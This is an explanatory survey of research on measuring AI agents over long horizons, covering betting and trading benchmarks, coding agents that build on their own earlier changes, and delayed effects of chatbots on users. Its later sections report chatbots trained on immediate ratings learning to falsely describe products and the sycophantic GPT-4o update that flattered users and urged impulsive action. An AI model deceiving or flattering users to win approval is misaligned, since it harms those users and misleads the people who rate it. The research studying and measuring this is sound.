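Grady and colleagues built KellyBench to test whether language-model agents can grow a bankroll over a season of football betting. One episode covers the 120 matchdays of the 2023–24 English Premier League season. On each matchday the agent sees the fixtures and the bookmakers' final odds, and it can write and run code to build a prediction model. It can bet on the result (home win, draw, or away win) or on whether the match will have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. The environment then settles the bets and releases the new results and player statistics. The agent starts with match records going back to 1993 and player data from 2008, but has no internet access. Its reward for each matchday is the change in the logarithm of its bankroll, so the rewards add up to the log growth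 for the season.

Five models played the season five times each, and every one of them lost money on average:

| Model | Mean return | Best run | Worst run | Prediction error compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | +0.068 |
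| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | +0.080 |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost the entire bankroll.

The ranking by mean return is slightly inconsistent with the benchmark's own reward, which is based on log growth. A run that ends with nothing has a log growth of minus infinity, which no profit in another run can offset, so the three models with such a run would tie for last place by average log growth. Under mean return, Gemini's one good season partly offsets its bankruptcies.

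An agent could have beaten all five averages by betting almost nothing. The bookmakers' margin was about 5.3%, so a bettor whose probabilities only matched the market's would lose about 5% of every stake, and Kelly's formula would set that bettor's stakes to zero. The rules required at least one bet per matchday but allowed penny stakes. A penny on each of 120 matchdays costs at most £1.20 out of the actual starting bankroll of £220. One GPT-5.4 run switched to penny bets after concluding from its results that it had no edge.

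Grady and colleagues conclude that poor prediction was the main cause of the losses and that poor staking often made them worse. The last column of the table supports this by comparing the models' log loss with that of the odds. Log loss penalises a forecaster for giving a low probability to what then happens. On the bets they placed, all five models had higher log loss than the odds, and the models with larger gaps lost more money.

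By the growth formula, a gap of 0.016 would shrink a full Kelly bettor's bankroll by about 1.6% per bet, even with no bookmaker's margin. GPT-5.4 placed an average of 115 bets per season, which at that rate would leave about 16% of the bankroll. It kept 92%, so its cautious stakes prevented most of that loss. Better staking could have slowed the other models' losses too, but it couldn't have given them an edge. Replaying each agent's own predictions with different stakes would directly separate the effect of its predictions from the effect of its staking.

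Many agents described sensible staking rules but didn't follow them. Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning, yet in nine of the 25 runs the agent placed bets without any principled rule. In seven runs the agent wrote code for the Kelly stake and never called it. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function that staked a quarter of the Kelly amount, but the model repeatedly failed to format its tool calls and never used the function in its betting loop. The run ended with an accidental bet of 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton.

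The predictions were also weak for Luton because the Premier League records contained none of its matches. The club had not played in the top division since 1992. In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent had no general way of handling newly promoted teams. In one GLM-5 run, the agent noticed on the first matchday that its apparent edge on Luton came from missing data. It stopped betting on the club but kept betting on the other two promoted teams.

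Runs in which the agent kept updating its approach lost 11% on average, compared with 70% for runs in which it never did. Stronger models updated more often, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of updating from the quality of the model.

Grady and colleagues also asked former staff of betting funds for a 52-point checklist of good practice. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, earned 26.5% of the points. Giving it a library of research papers or a different software harness didn't improve its returns, but giving it the checklist raised its score to 55% and its mean return over three runs to −0.7%. This suggests that part of the problem was choosing a method rather than carrying one out.

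A person with two years' experience of football modelling was given a week to build a system and made 5.1% from 39 bets. The system had a 38% chance of losing money over the season, according to its own probabilities. An AI researcher with no betting experience lost 4.3%, and a well-known statistical model from the 1990s lost 15.4%. Each result comes from one run over one season, so together they are weak evidence of how far people are ahead of the agents.

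The sample of agent runs is also small, partly because one run of a model like GPT-5.4 costs about $2,000. When Grady and colleagues resampled the matchday results of Claude Opus 4.6, about a third of the simulated seasons made a profit. The difference between Opus and GPT-5.4 was not statistically significant. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the scores describe the agents of early 2026.

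Some of the models had probably seen the season's results in training. GPT-5.4 recalled the score of one match in its reasoning, then wrote that it had to rely on its prediction model, as the instructions required. If future agents do well on this season, a developer will have to check that they aren't using remembered results.

### Two fleets of trading agents

Barton and colleagues followed agents that members of the public had set up to trade cryptocurrency at live prices. In the first fleet, 3,505 agents traded real money for 21 days in early 2026 and paid a 2.3% fee on every swap. Only 16.2% finished with a profit. The second fleet ran from June to August 2026 and mostly used practice accounts with $10,000 of pretend money. Its agents traded perpetual futures, contracts that track a price and let a trader take a position several times larger than the money behind it, a multiple called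 leverage. The exchange liquidates, or closes, a position if losses use up most of the money behind it.

In the second fleet, 43.2% of 6,400 closed positions moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within a day. Of those, 49.3% still closed at a loss, and only 13.3% kept at least half of their largest gain.

Prices that move at random would also often rise by 3% and fall back, so these figures don't prove that the agents sold badly. A better test is to replay the same positions with a different exit rule. Barton and colleagues tried one that closes a position automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. It improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position (95% interval 0.21 to 0.57), and about 60% of the improvement came from preventing liquidations. The agents' own exits therefore cost money, mainly in a few disastrous positions. But none of the 16 exit rules tested made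 the fleet profitable, because the agents were no good at predicting which way prices would move.

Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of human retail traders on the same exchange. These win rates correctly rank the agents below the human traders, but they don't show how the losses were distributed. Liquidations made up only 3.2% of the 6,400 positions but accounted for 74% of the money lost on losing trades. Closing bad positions early could lower an agent's win rate and still improve its results.

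The agents also chose their stakes without regard to risk. When the edge is small, the Kelly stake is roughly the expected return divided by the variance of returns. Barton and colleagues sorted the positions into six equal groups by recent price volatility. Volatility was 5.7 times higher in the most volatile group than in the least volatile, yet median leverage was 5 in every group. If the expected return were the same in both groups, the Kelly stake would be about 32 times smaller in the most volatile one. Even if expected returns rose in proportion to volatility, it would still be 5.7 times smaller. Since the fleet had no measurable edge, the growth-maximising stake was probably zero in every group.

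Much of this came from the way users had configured the agents. A slider for risk tolerance strongly predicted leverage, and one combination of settings accounted for about 11% of positions but 62% of liquidations. Asking the model to calculate how far the price was from liquidation before it traded didn't help. Agents that stated this distance took positions of the same size as before and had more liquidations than those that didn't (5.8% against 1.2%), perhaps because they stated it when they were already planning an aggressive trade. As in KellyBench, being able to do the calculation was not enough. Barton and colleagues recommend putting the limits in the software that places the orders, so that leverage falls automatically as volatility rises.

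The practice accounts probably overstate the second fleet's results. They left out slippage, the cost of trading at a worse price than the one displayed, and the regular payments that holders of perpetual futures make to each other. They also liquidated positions later than the real exchange would have.

### Why cumulative return is a poor ranking

Final wealth is often the result the user cares about, and ranking agents by total return shows which one made the most money over a past period. But the ranking is weak evidence of which agent will make the most next time, because luck and the movement of the whole market can easily outweigh the effect of the agent's choices.

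Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested six small and mid-sized models on 56 large American stocks in three periods: the 2020 crash and rebound, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market of 2026. The agents traded once every five days and could hold only stocks or cash. Runs that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In the 2026 period, the best and worst models were only 8.7 points apart, so a single run isn't enough to rank most of them reliably.

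The market's movement is a larger problem than the seed. Wang used a regression to split each run's return into a part explained by exposure to the market and to common investment styles, such as holding growth stocks or recent winners, and a remainder called alpha. In the median run, the exposures accounted for 78% of the return. In anonymised runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 had the best return of the six models in 2022, because its portfolio hardly moved with the falling market, but it came fifth in the rising market of 2026. A leaderboard for either year would mostly have ranked the models by how much stock they held. A developer can change how much stock an agent holds with a single instruction. Telling one agent to keep 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain cut its average share in stocks by about 30 percentage points.

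None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. This is weak evidence against skill in any single run, because a year of daily returns gives a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points a year, so only an alpha of around 14% would be significant. Detecting a real edge of 3.6% a year would take about 16 years of trading. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which suggests that these agents had little skill. Wang also replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same sector on the same day. On average, the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random choices, compared with the 50th expected from an agent with no skill.

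*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models on large Chinese stocks from January 2024 to April 2026. Exposure to the market and to investment styles also explained most of the returns in this study. Apart from that exposure, stock selection contributed about nothing for one model and lost money for the other nine.

A model can also do well in tests on past prices by remembering what happened. One model in Wang's study, given no data, guessed how stocks had moved in 2022, and its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. The correlation fell to 0.25 for periods after its training data ended. When Zhu and colleagues gave a model only price data and the ticker, it recommended a company as a "defensive blue-chip". It declined to trade in all 25 trials when they hid the tickers and left the numbers unchanged. Both studies therefore disguise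 company names and dates.

A test can show a false profit if it mishandles the timing of news. Wang tested a simple rule that buys after good headlines and sells short after bad ones. The rule gained 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date, because some headlines came out after the market had closed and the rule traded on them at earlier prices. When the rule could trade only after publication, it lost 0.07% per trade.

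The same noise can spoil an agent's learning. Some trading agents keep written lessons from earlier trades and give more weight to lessons they used in profitable ones. In *MemTrial*, Wu, Cai and Wang (2026) found that this credit mostly reflected how the market moved after a lesson was used, rather than the lesson's effect. To measure that effect, they had a model draft its decision on every date with different combinations of four lessons, then compared the results. Across three benchmarks, one of them in two versions, the credit a lesson received had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the return of a portfolio that held every asset in equal amounts, but only −0.03 to 0.11 with the difference the lesson had made.

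Wu and colleagues instead score a lesson by comparing drafts that use it with drafts from the same date that don't. All the drafts face the same market, so its movement cancels out. The training method GRPO relies on the same kind of cancellation when it compares attempts at one task. This cancellation hid real harm from the agent's earlier action in the button example, but in trading it removes noise, as long as the agent's orders are too small to move prices.

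Their agent also checks whether these scores have predicted results on later dates, and it stays close to the equal-weight portfolio until they have. On two of the benchmarks, it finished at most 2.2% below that portfolio, while the best of the agents that learned from past trades in other ways finished 15% to 38% below it.

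## Checking whether finished tasks make later ones harder

When a coding agent finishes a task, its changes usually stay in the codebase, and the next task starts from them. A change can pass every test for its own task and still make the next one harder. Standard benchmarks can't detect this. SWE-bench, which has agents fix real bugs in open-source projects, starts every task from the human developers' code, so agents never build on their own work. Letting an agent's changes accumulate isn't enough to show whether they made later tasks harder. If the agent fails the fifth task, the cause could be the code it inherited or the difficulty of the task itself.

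### Running the same task from two histories

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated the two causes by running each later task twice. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 series of three maintenance tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. Most tasks are small, and the developers' own solutions changed a median of 17 lines. Each task comes with a short written request and a set of automated tests that the agent never sees. For each series:

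1. The agent does the first task twice, both times from the original code.
2. It does the second task twice, once from the developers' solution to the first task and once from its own.
3. It does the third task twice, once from the developers' solutions to both earlier tasks and once from the code that its own two changes produced.

The model, the limits on each run and the tests stay the same. The agent also starts every task in a new session with no memory of the earlier ones, so only the code differs. (A later section covers the opposite arrangement, in which memory persists and the code resets.) If Y is 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one,

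effect of the agent's own history = average of (Y from its own code − Y from the developers' code)

Pan and colleagues first replayed the developers' solutions in order. They kept a series only if the tests for the current task and all earlier ones passed at every step, and they retired the few tests for behaviour that the developers later changed on purpose. Therefore, if an earlier test fails during the agent's run, the agent's code must be the cause.

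The experiment covered five coding systems with two models each, which gave 1,996 pairs of later tasks. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2), and their success rate was lower in all ten combinations of system and model. On the first task, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the loss. The loss grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

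The owner of a codebase usually wants earlier features to keep working. When success also required all earlier tests to pass, the success rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%. Few series stayed fully correct for long. The figures for the best combination, the OpenHands system with the GPT-5.6-Luna model, imply that 52 of its 100 series were correct after one task, 29 after two and 24 after three.

An agent's mistake in one task can make it fail the next. Pan and colleagues asked an agent to modify a program that reads code changes so that it accepts them as a string. The developers had made the string behave like an open file, but the agent split it into lines, which removed the line endings and failed the hidden tests. The next task was to accept strings in a second place. The same agent treated the string like a file and succeeded when it started from the developers' code, but when it started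 from its own code, it copied its faulty line-splitting and failed.

### Most of the loss comes from failures already in the code

Pan and colleagues then split the pairs by whether the agent's own starting code already failed any earlier tests:

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | Change in rate of solving the new task | New task solved and earlier tests pass, from developers' code | The same, from agent's code |
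|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 points | 33.6% | 19.6% |

About two-thirds of the starting codebases already failed earlier tests, and those codebases account for roughly nine-tenths of the 5.6-point loss. Where the earlier tests passed, the change of −1.4 points in the table is not distinguishable from zero (95% interval from −4.0 to +1.1).

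Some of the 14.0-point loss follows from the stricter definition of success, because an agent that inherits a failing test must make it pass without being told about it. Many of the inherited failures also come from unfinished work rather than from breaking code that used to work. The agents solved only about 43% of first tasks, and in 28% of the cases with inherited failures they had produced no valid change for the preceding task. But the inherited failures did make new work harder. Even when the inherited code ran but gave wrong results, the share of new tasks the agents solved was 4.4 points lower than when they started from the developers' code.

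Code that passes the tests for earlier tasks can still cause failures in later ones. In a scheduling library, an agent had to make old code run under Python 3. The developers defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent rewrote only the lines the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. By the third task, other code in the file relied on the shared names, and 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version with errors unrelated to the request.

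Pan and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that agent-written code that keeps earlier tests passing is as good a starting point as the developers' code. After they removed tasks that earlier changes had already solved, the data were still compatible with a loss of almost 4 points on the new task. They also tested at most two inherited changes, in fairly small codebases.

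### How agents' code gets messier

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures the structure of the code as well as its behaviour. It contains 36 programming problems, each with three to eight steps, for 196 steps in total. The agent starts with an empty folder and extends its own program at every step. The instructions describe only the program's external behaviour, so the agent has to choose the internal design and build on it in later steps. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later steps add other programming languages and searches by code structure, so an agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout the first version has a lot to rewrite.

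Their main measure of structure is *erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function:

mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. Its mass therefore rose from about 80 to about 1,425. The agent had replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with seven nearly identical blocks of its own code. A second measure, *verbosity*, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns.

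Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. No agent passed every step of any problem. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed all the new tests at 28.1% of steps, and all the tests, including those from earlier steps, at 14.8%.

Agents' code was also twice as eroded as the code in 473 human-maintained Python projects (an average of 0.68 against 0.34) and 2.3 times as verbose. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects for which Orlanski and colleagues could measure the trend. The comparison is suggestive, but no human programmers attempted the same 36 problems, and the tasks were quite different. The agents built small programs from scratch in a few large steps, while the human projects were mostly established and were sampled at up to 30 points in their histories.

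Better instructions helped at the start. Orlanski and colleagues told three models to avoid clutter such as needless checks, deep nesting and oversized functions. GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, and the other two models' fell by less. Quality still declined from step to step at about the same rate, except for GPT 5.4, whose code improved slightly. The instructions also lowered the share of steps that passed every test by an average of 2.4 points. Asking for a plan first also produced cleaner code, but lowered that share by 3.6 points. The two prompts raised the cost per step by an average of 12%.

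### Does messy code matter if it works?

SWE-Maintain (Pan et al.) seems to show that agents' code does no harm as long as the tests pass, while SlopCodeBench (Orlanski et al.) shows the code steadily getting worse. The results are compatible because SWE-Maintain measured the effect on the next task and SlopCodeBench measured how the code looked.

Orlanski and colleagues checked whether erosion predicted trouble at the next step. Its correlation with the next step's pass rate was only −0.018, and its correlation with that step's cost was 0.167. Program length predicted cost much better, with a correlation of 0.502. The average cost of a step more than doubled between the start and end of a problem, but some of that increase would probably happen with tidy code too, because programs grow and later requests may be harder.

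A more direct test is to change how tidy the code is without changing what it does. For *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) used agents to clutter three clean codebases and tidy three messy ones, which gave them six pairs. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times each on both the clean and messy versions. It passed the tests equally often on both, but on clean code it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and made 34% fewer returns to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the code analyser they used to measure cleanliness, so the equal pass rates are probably not what the company hoped for. However, the experiment covers only one task at a time.

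The best evidence against Pan and colleagues' conclusion is in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* by Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026). They emptied selected functions in existing codebases, had an agent rewrite them, and kept the new versions only if all the existing tests passed. The same agent then attempted a real bug fix or feature request twice, starting once from its rewritten code and once from the human original. Its success rate was lower when it started from its own code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 13.1 points. The average loss was about 5.5 points over the 406 tasks they could compare across all four models.

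So code that passes its tests can still be a worse starting point, but the usual measures of complexity didn't predict which tasks would fail. The clearest warning sign in the rewritten code was a change in how it checked inputs or handled errors. For example, an agent's function might quietly return a default value where the human version raised an error. Among tasks that succeeded from only one of the two versions, such a change multiplied the odds that it was the human version by 1.83. The problem looks more like broken behaviour that the tests missed than untidy code. This is only a partial explanation, because when Patel and colleagues had a model trace the failures, it linked about a fifth of them to these changes.

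Differences in the design of the two experiments may account for the rest of the disagreement. Patel and colleagues had agents rewrite the functions that the next task needed, whereas more than a quarter of the later tasks in SWE-Maintain didn't depend on the earlier ones. The largest losses Patel and colleagues found were on a benchmark with bigger changes across several files. They also discarded rewrites that already passed any of the next task's tests, which may have removed some of the agents' best work and exaggerated the loss.

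These experiments suggest that messy code mainly makes the next task take more work, while changed behaviour makes it more likely to fail, whether or not a test catches the change. This could differ after dozens of changes, when more clutter has built up.

### What happens over longer series

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had agents carry out between 9 and 23 larger pieces of work on each of seven codebases. Agents scored over 80% when each piece started from the developers' code, but at most 38% when they built on their own earlier code. The score is based on the share of new features that work, minus a penalty for *regressions*, which are tests that used to pass and now fail. Agents kept adding working features at a fairly steady rate, but regressions accumulated faster than agents repaired them.

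This drop is much larger than the one in SWE-Maintain, but the two aren't directly comparable. An unrepaired regression can lower the score for every later piece of work, so the same mistake may count many times. The agents also kept some of their working memory between pieces, so the result mixes the effects of inherited code and inherited context.

In *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), agents worked for up to 20 rounds to reproduce changes that had taken human developers an average of 71 commits, or saved updates. Most of the 20 models avoided regressions entirely in fewer than a quarter of the projects. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the models. This is weak evidence that code inherited from earlier rounds caused the increase, because agents tended to solve the easy problems first and nobody ran the later rounds from the developers' code for comparison.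 Both agents in each team also had instructions not to run the tests themselves.

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) put models in 15-round tournaments where each model improved its own game-playing program between rounds. The codebases became messy and repetitive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of rounds overall but less than a third of rounds that followed a loss. The model may have been stuck with a bad design, but a model that has just lost is also more likely to be facing a strong opponent. Models that edited their code more did not clearly win more or less often.

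Evidence from real projects is more encouraging. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 proposed changes from five commercial agents and human contributors through review and 90 days of maintenance. No agent's code needed more maintenance per line than human code. Developers reversed changes by OpenAI's Codex half as often as human changes, and changes by another agent, Devin, 1.3 times as often. Because human reviewers could reject bad work first, these figures describe agents and reviewers together.

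None of these longer studies separates the effects of messy code from those of broken behaviour. To separate them, a developer could repair every failing test after each task, let the agent continue for 20 or 30 tasks, and keep comparing its results with those of runs that start from the developers' code. The results should stay level if only broken behaviour matters, but a gap should open if messy code eventually matters too, even though all the tests pass.

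### Testing other kinds of shared state

The paired test works for anything that one episode leaves for the next, such as customer records, a calendar or a warehouse's stock. Suppose a help-desk agent gets a request to change the delivery address on an order. It writes the new address in the notes and tells the customer that everything is fine. A week later, the customer asks for a replacement, and it goes to the old address. A test of either conversation alone could miss the cause. A developer can look for such problems as follows:

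1. List everything that persists after an episode and that the agent can change.
2. Write series of tasks in which later ones use what earlier ones changed, with checks on the resulting records as well as on the agent's replies.
3. Carry out a correct solution to each series and confirm that all the checks pass at every step.
4. Run each later task from the correct records and from the agent's own, with everything else the same. Run the first task twice from the same records to see how much results vary by chance.
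5. Record whether the agent completed the new task and whether all the earlier checks still pass.
6. Compare the results separately for starting records that pass the earlier checks and those that don't.

If the loss appears only where earlier checks fail, the developer should catch and repair those failures before the next task begins. If it also appears where those checks pass, they are probably missing something, and the developer should look for it in the failed pairs.

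The test needs a fair number of pairs. Let b be the number of tasks the agent completes only from the correct records, c the number it completes only from its own, and n the total number of pairs. The standard error of the difference is about

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For the stricter measure in SWE-Maintain, b was 346, c was 66 and n was 1,996, which gives a standard error of about 1 percentage point. If the two runs disagree on a fifth of tasks, a developer needs about 620 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point loss. Tasks that share a codebase or database tend to succeed or fail together, so the number of pairs needed is actually higher.

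The safest choice is to keep all the tests from earlier tasks, plus those that passed before the agent started work, and to retire one only when a later request deliberately changes the behaviour it checks. Given the failures above, it is also worth adding tests for invalid inputs, error messages, default values and other parts of the system that rely on what the agent changed. Pan and colleagues recommend running the earlier tests after every change, while the cause of a failure is still easy to find. In the runs that Deng and colleagues studied, agents that tested their work regularly but not constantly scored highest, and those that kept editing the same files with little testing scored lowest.

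An assessment of the codebase's overall state should count every failing test, whoever caused the failure. Scoring or training on a single episode is fairer if only tests that passed before the agent's change and fail after it are counted. This penalizes the episode that did the damage, as the developer does in the button example by subtracting the later loss from the score for pressing.

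## Measuring effects on users that appear after the episode

A rating given at the end of a chatbot conversation comes too early to capture later effects on the user. The software may reset when the conversation ends, but the user leaves with a purchase, a decision or a slightly changed habit. Developers also can't copy a user or restore one to an earlier state, as they can with a codebase when they want to run a coding task twice from the same starting point.

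### How bad advice earns a good rating

Developers commonly train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. But a reply often helps or harms only through what the user does next, so the rater has to guess the consequences. As Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out, the reply can influence that guess. They distinguish two estimates of the user's benefit:

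foresight value = expected benefit, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected benefit, given a forecast that the reply can't influence

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer has it. Liang and colleagues score leaving without a purchase as 0, buying an unsuitable set as −1, and buying a suitable one as up to 1, depending on its price. If the chatbot is honest, the shopper gets 0 and may be disappointed. If it falsely describes one of the sets as 8K and the shopper buys it, the shopper expects a benefit of up to 1 but gets −1. When the shopper rates the chatbot before the television arrives, training on that rating favours the false claim.

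Harm can also build up through repetition. Someone who gets instant agreement from a chatbot every evening may find friends less satisfying a month later, even if no single conversation looks bad. To detect this, a developer has to follow the same people over many conversations.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which it began withdrawing on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its chat models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial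 on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it ran before launch tracked sycophancy. In a small A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI launched it because of the positive results from users. Those results came from ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they had much the same weakness as the new reward signal. A test of users' approval is unlikely to reveal that training on their approval has made a model too agreeable.

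In its first statement, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This is plausible, but OpenAI didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so it's unclear how much that signal contributed to the flattery. The flattery was also visible in individual replies, so a sycophancy test could have caught it before launch, without waiting to see how users fared.

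After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good, and planned to give more weight to hands-on testing. These changes should make it harder to release an obviously flattering model, but they don't measure what happens to users over weeks. In August 2026, *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal et al., 2026) still described existing reinforcement learning methods for language models as considering only immediate preferences. Companies don't publish everything they do, so this is better evidence about published methods than about current products.

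### Rating with hindsight

Liang and colleagues tried showing raters the consequences before asking for a judgement. Their chatbots advised users on products, restaurants or online courses. In each conversation, the chatbot could see a table with the prices and eight features of three options, while the user had to ask about the features. Training worked as follows:

1. A language model playing the user talks to the chatbot, then picks an option or none.
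2. A second model call simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the required resolution.
3. The simulated user compares two such experiences, and training favours the chatbot behaviour behind the better one.

Ordinary RLHF leaves out step 2. For each task, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons for training. These are the shopping results for a small model, Llama-2-7B, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1:

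| Feedback used in training | Average satisfaction rating | Average true benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average benefit of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated shoppers bought something that lacked the feature they needed.

The last row suggests that the simulator doesn't have to be very accurate. Its mistakes add noise, but the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating if its words can't change the simulated outcome. The developer therefore has to keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt when the simulator predicts how well a purchase will turn out.

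Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who made imaginary purchases with the help of pre-generated replies:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after deciding (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

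The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the better model. Training on immediate feedback also hurt performance outside shopping. It lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on a test of recognising false answers to general questions from 57% to 50%, while training on hindsight left it at 58%.

These tasks have unusually simple futures. The simulator only needed to work out whether a product met a stated requirement, and the human participants learned the answer within the same session. Slow effects are harder to include. With a discount rate of γ, the steps after the first N carry this share of the total weight:

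γᴺ⁺¹

Liang and colleagues prove that comparing two chatbots using N steps of hindsight gives an error of at most γ^N times the largest possible difference, where γ is the discount factor per step. With one step per day and γ = 0.99, this limit is still about 60% of the largest possible difference after fifty days.

A simulator could run for longer, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that simulated users become unrealistic over long periods and can fall into stereotypes. They also can't reveal harms that are absent from the simulator's training data. Simulated hindsight therefore looks promising for advice with a checkable result, but much less so for months of companionship. (A later section discusses judges who rely on their own foresight instead.)

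### Following people for several weeks

The more direct approach is to randomly assign people to different chatbots and measure how they are doing later. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues did this with 1,364 American adults over three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). Participants discussed personal dilemmas in 12 sessions with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or had no chatbot. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, so any effect that carried over from one session to the next was in the users.

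Participants consistently rated the sycophantic version as more helpful than the neutral one, but they also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small, the measure was exploratory, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics where uncritical agreement could do harm, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three versions, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

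A chatbot's appeal can also fade while attachment to it grows. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 2,028 British adults talked to a Llama model every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues adjusted the model's internal activations to make it warmer and more personal for some participants and colder for others. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. First impressions therefore exaggerated the appeal of the warmer versions, although people still rated those versions higher at the end.

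Over the same month, people became sadder about ending their conversations, and this sadness grew faster with the warmer versions. Those versions also raised people's interest in future AI companionship by about 6 points, but produced no measurable benefit to emotional or social health. Among a separate group who had only one session, the warmer versions had no detectable effect on interest in companionship a month later, so a test limited to single conversations would probably have missed the increase.

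Immediate measures can also make a chatbot look worse than it is. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Those who discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse straight afterwards than those who discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared two to three weeks later. About 75% of the people with a problem said they had followed the advice, yet they ended up no better off than the hobby group. People who followed advice reported greater well-being than those who didn't, but this was equally true in the hobby group, so it may reflect who tends to follow advice.

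Surveys without random assignment have a similar difficulty. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people, but people who are becoming isolated may also turn to chatbots more. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a four-week trial in which the assigned kinds of chatbot and conversation had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. Participants who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers hadn't assigned the amount of use, so this doesn't show that heavier use caused the worse outcomes.

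### Google's experiments on search ads

Google faced a similar problem with ads well before chatbots. Showing more ads can raise revenue immediately, but people who keep seeing poor ads may learn to ignore them. Suppose extra ads raise revenue by 6% at first, and users' willingness to click then falls by 8%. Revenue ends up at 1.06 × 0.92 = 0.975 of its original level, a loss of 2.5%.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, measured such learning by showing one group of users the new ads for months, then showing that group and the comparison group identical ads. Any remaining difference had to come from what the users had seen before. Running an ordinary A/B test for longer didn't work, because seasons and changes to the system could shift the immediate effect by more than the learned effect.

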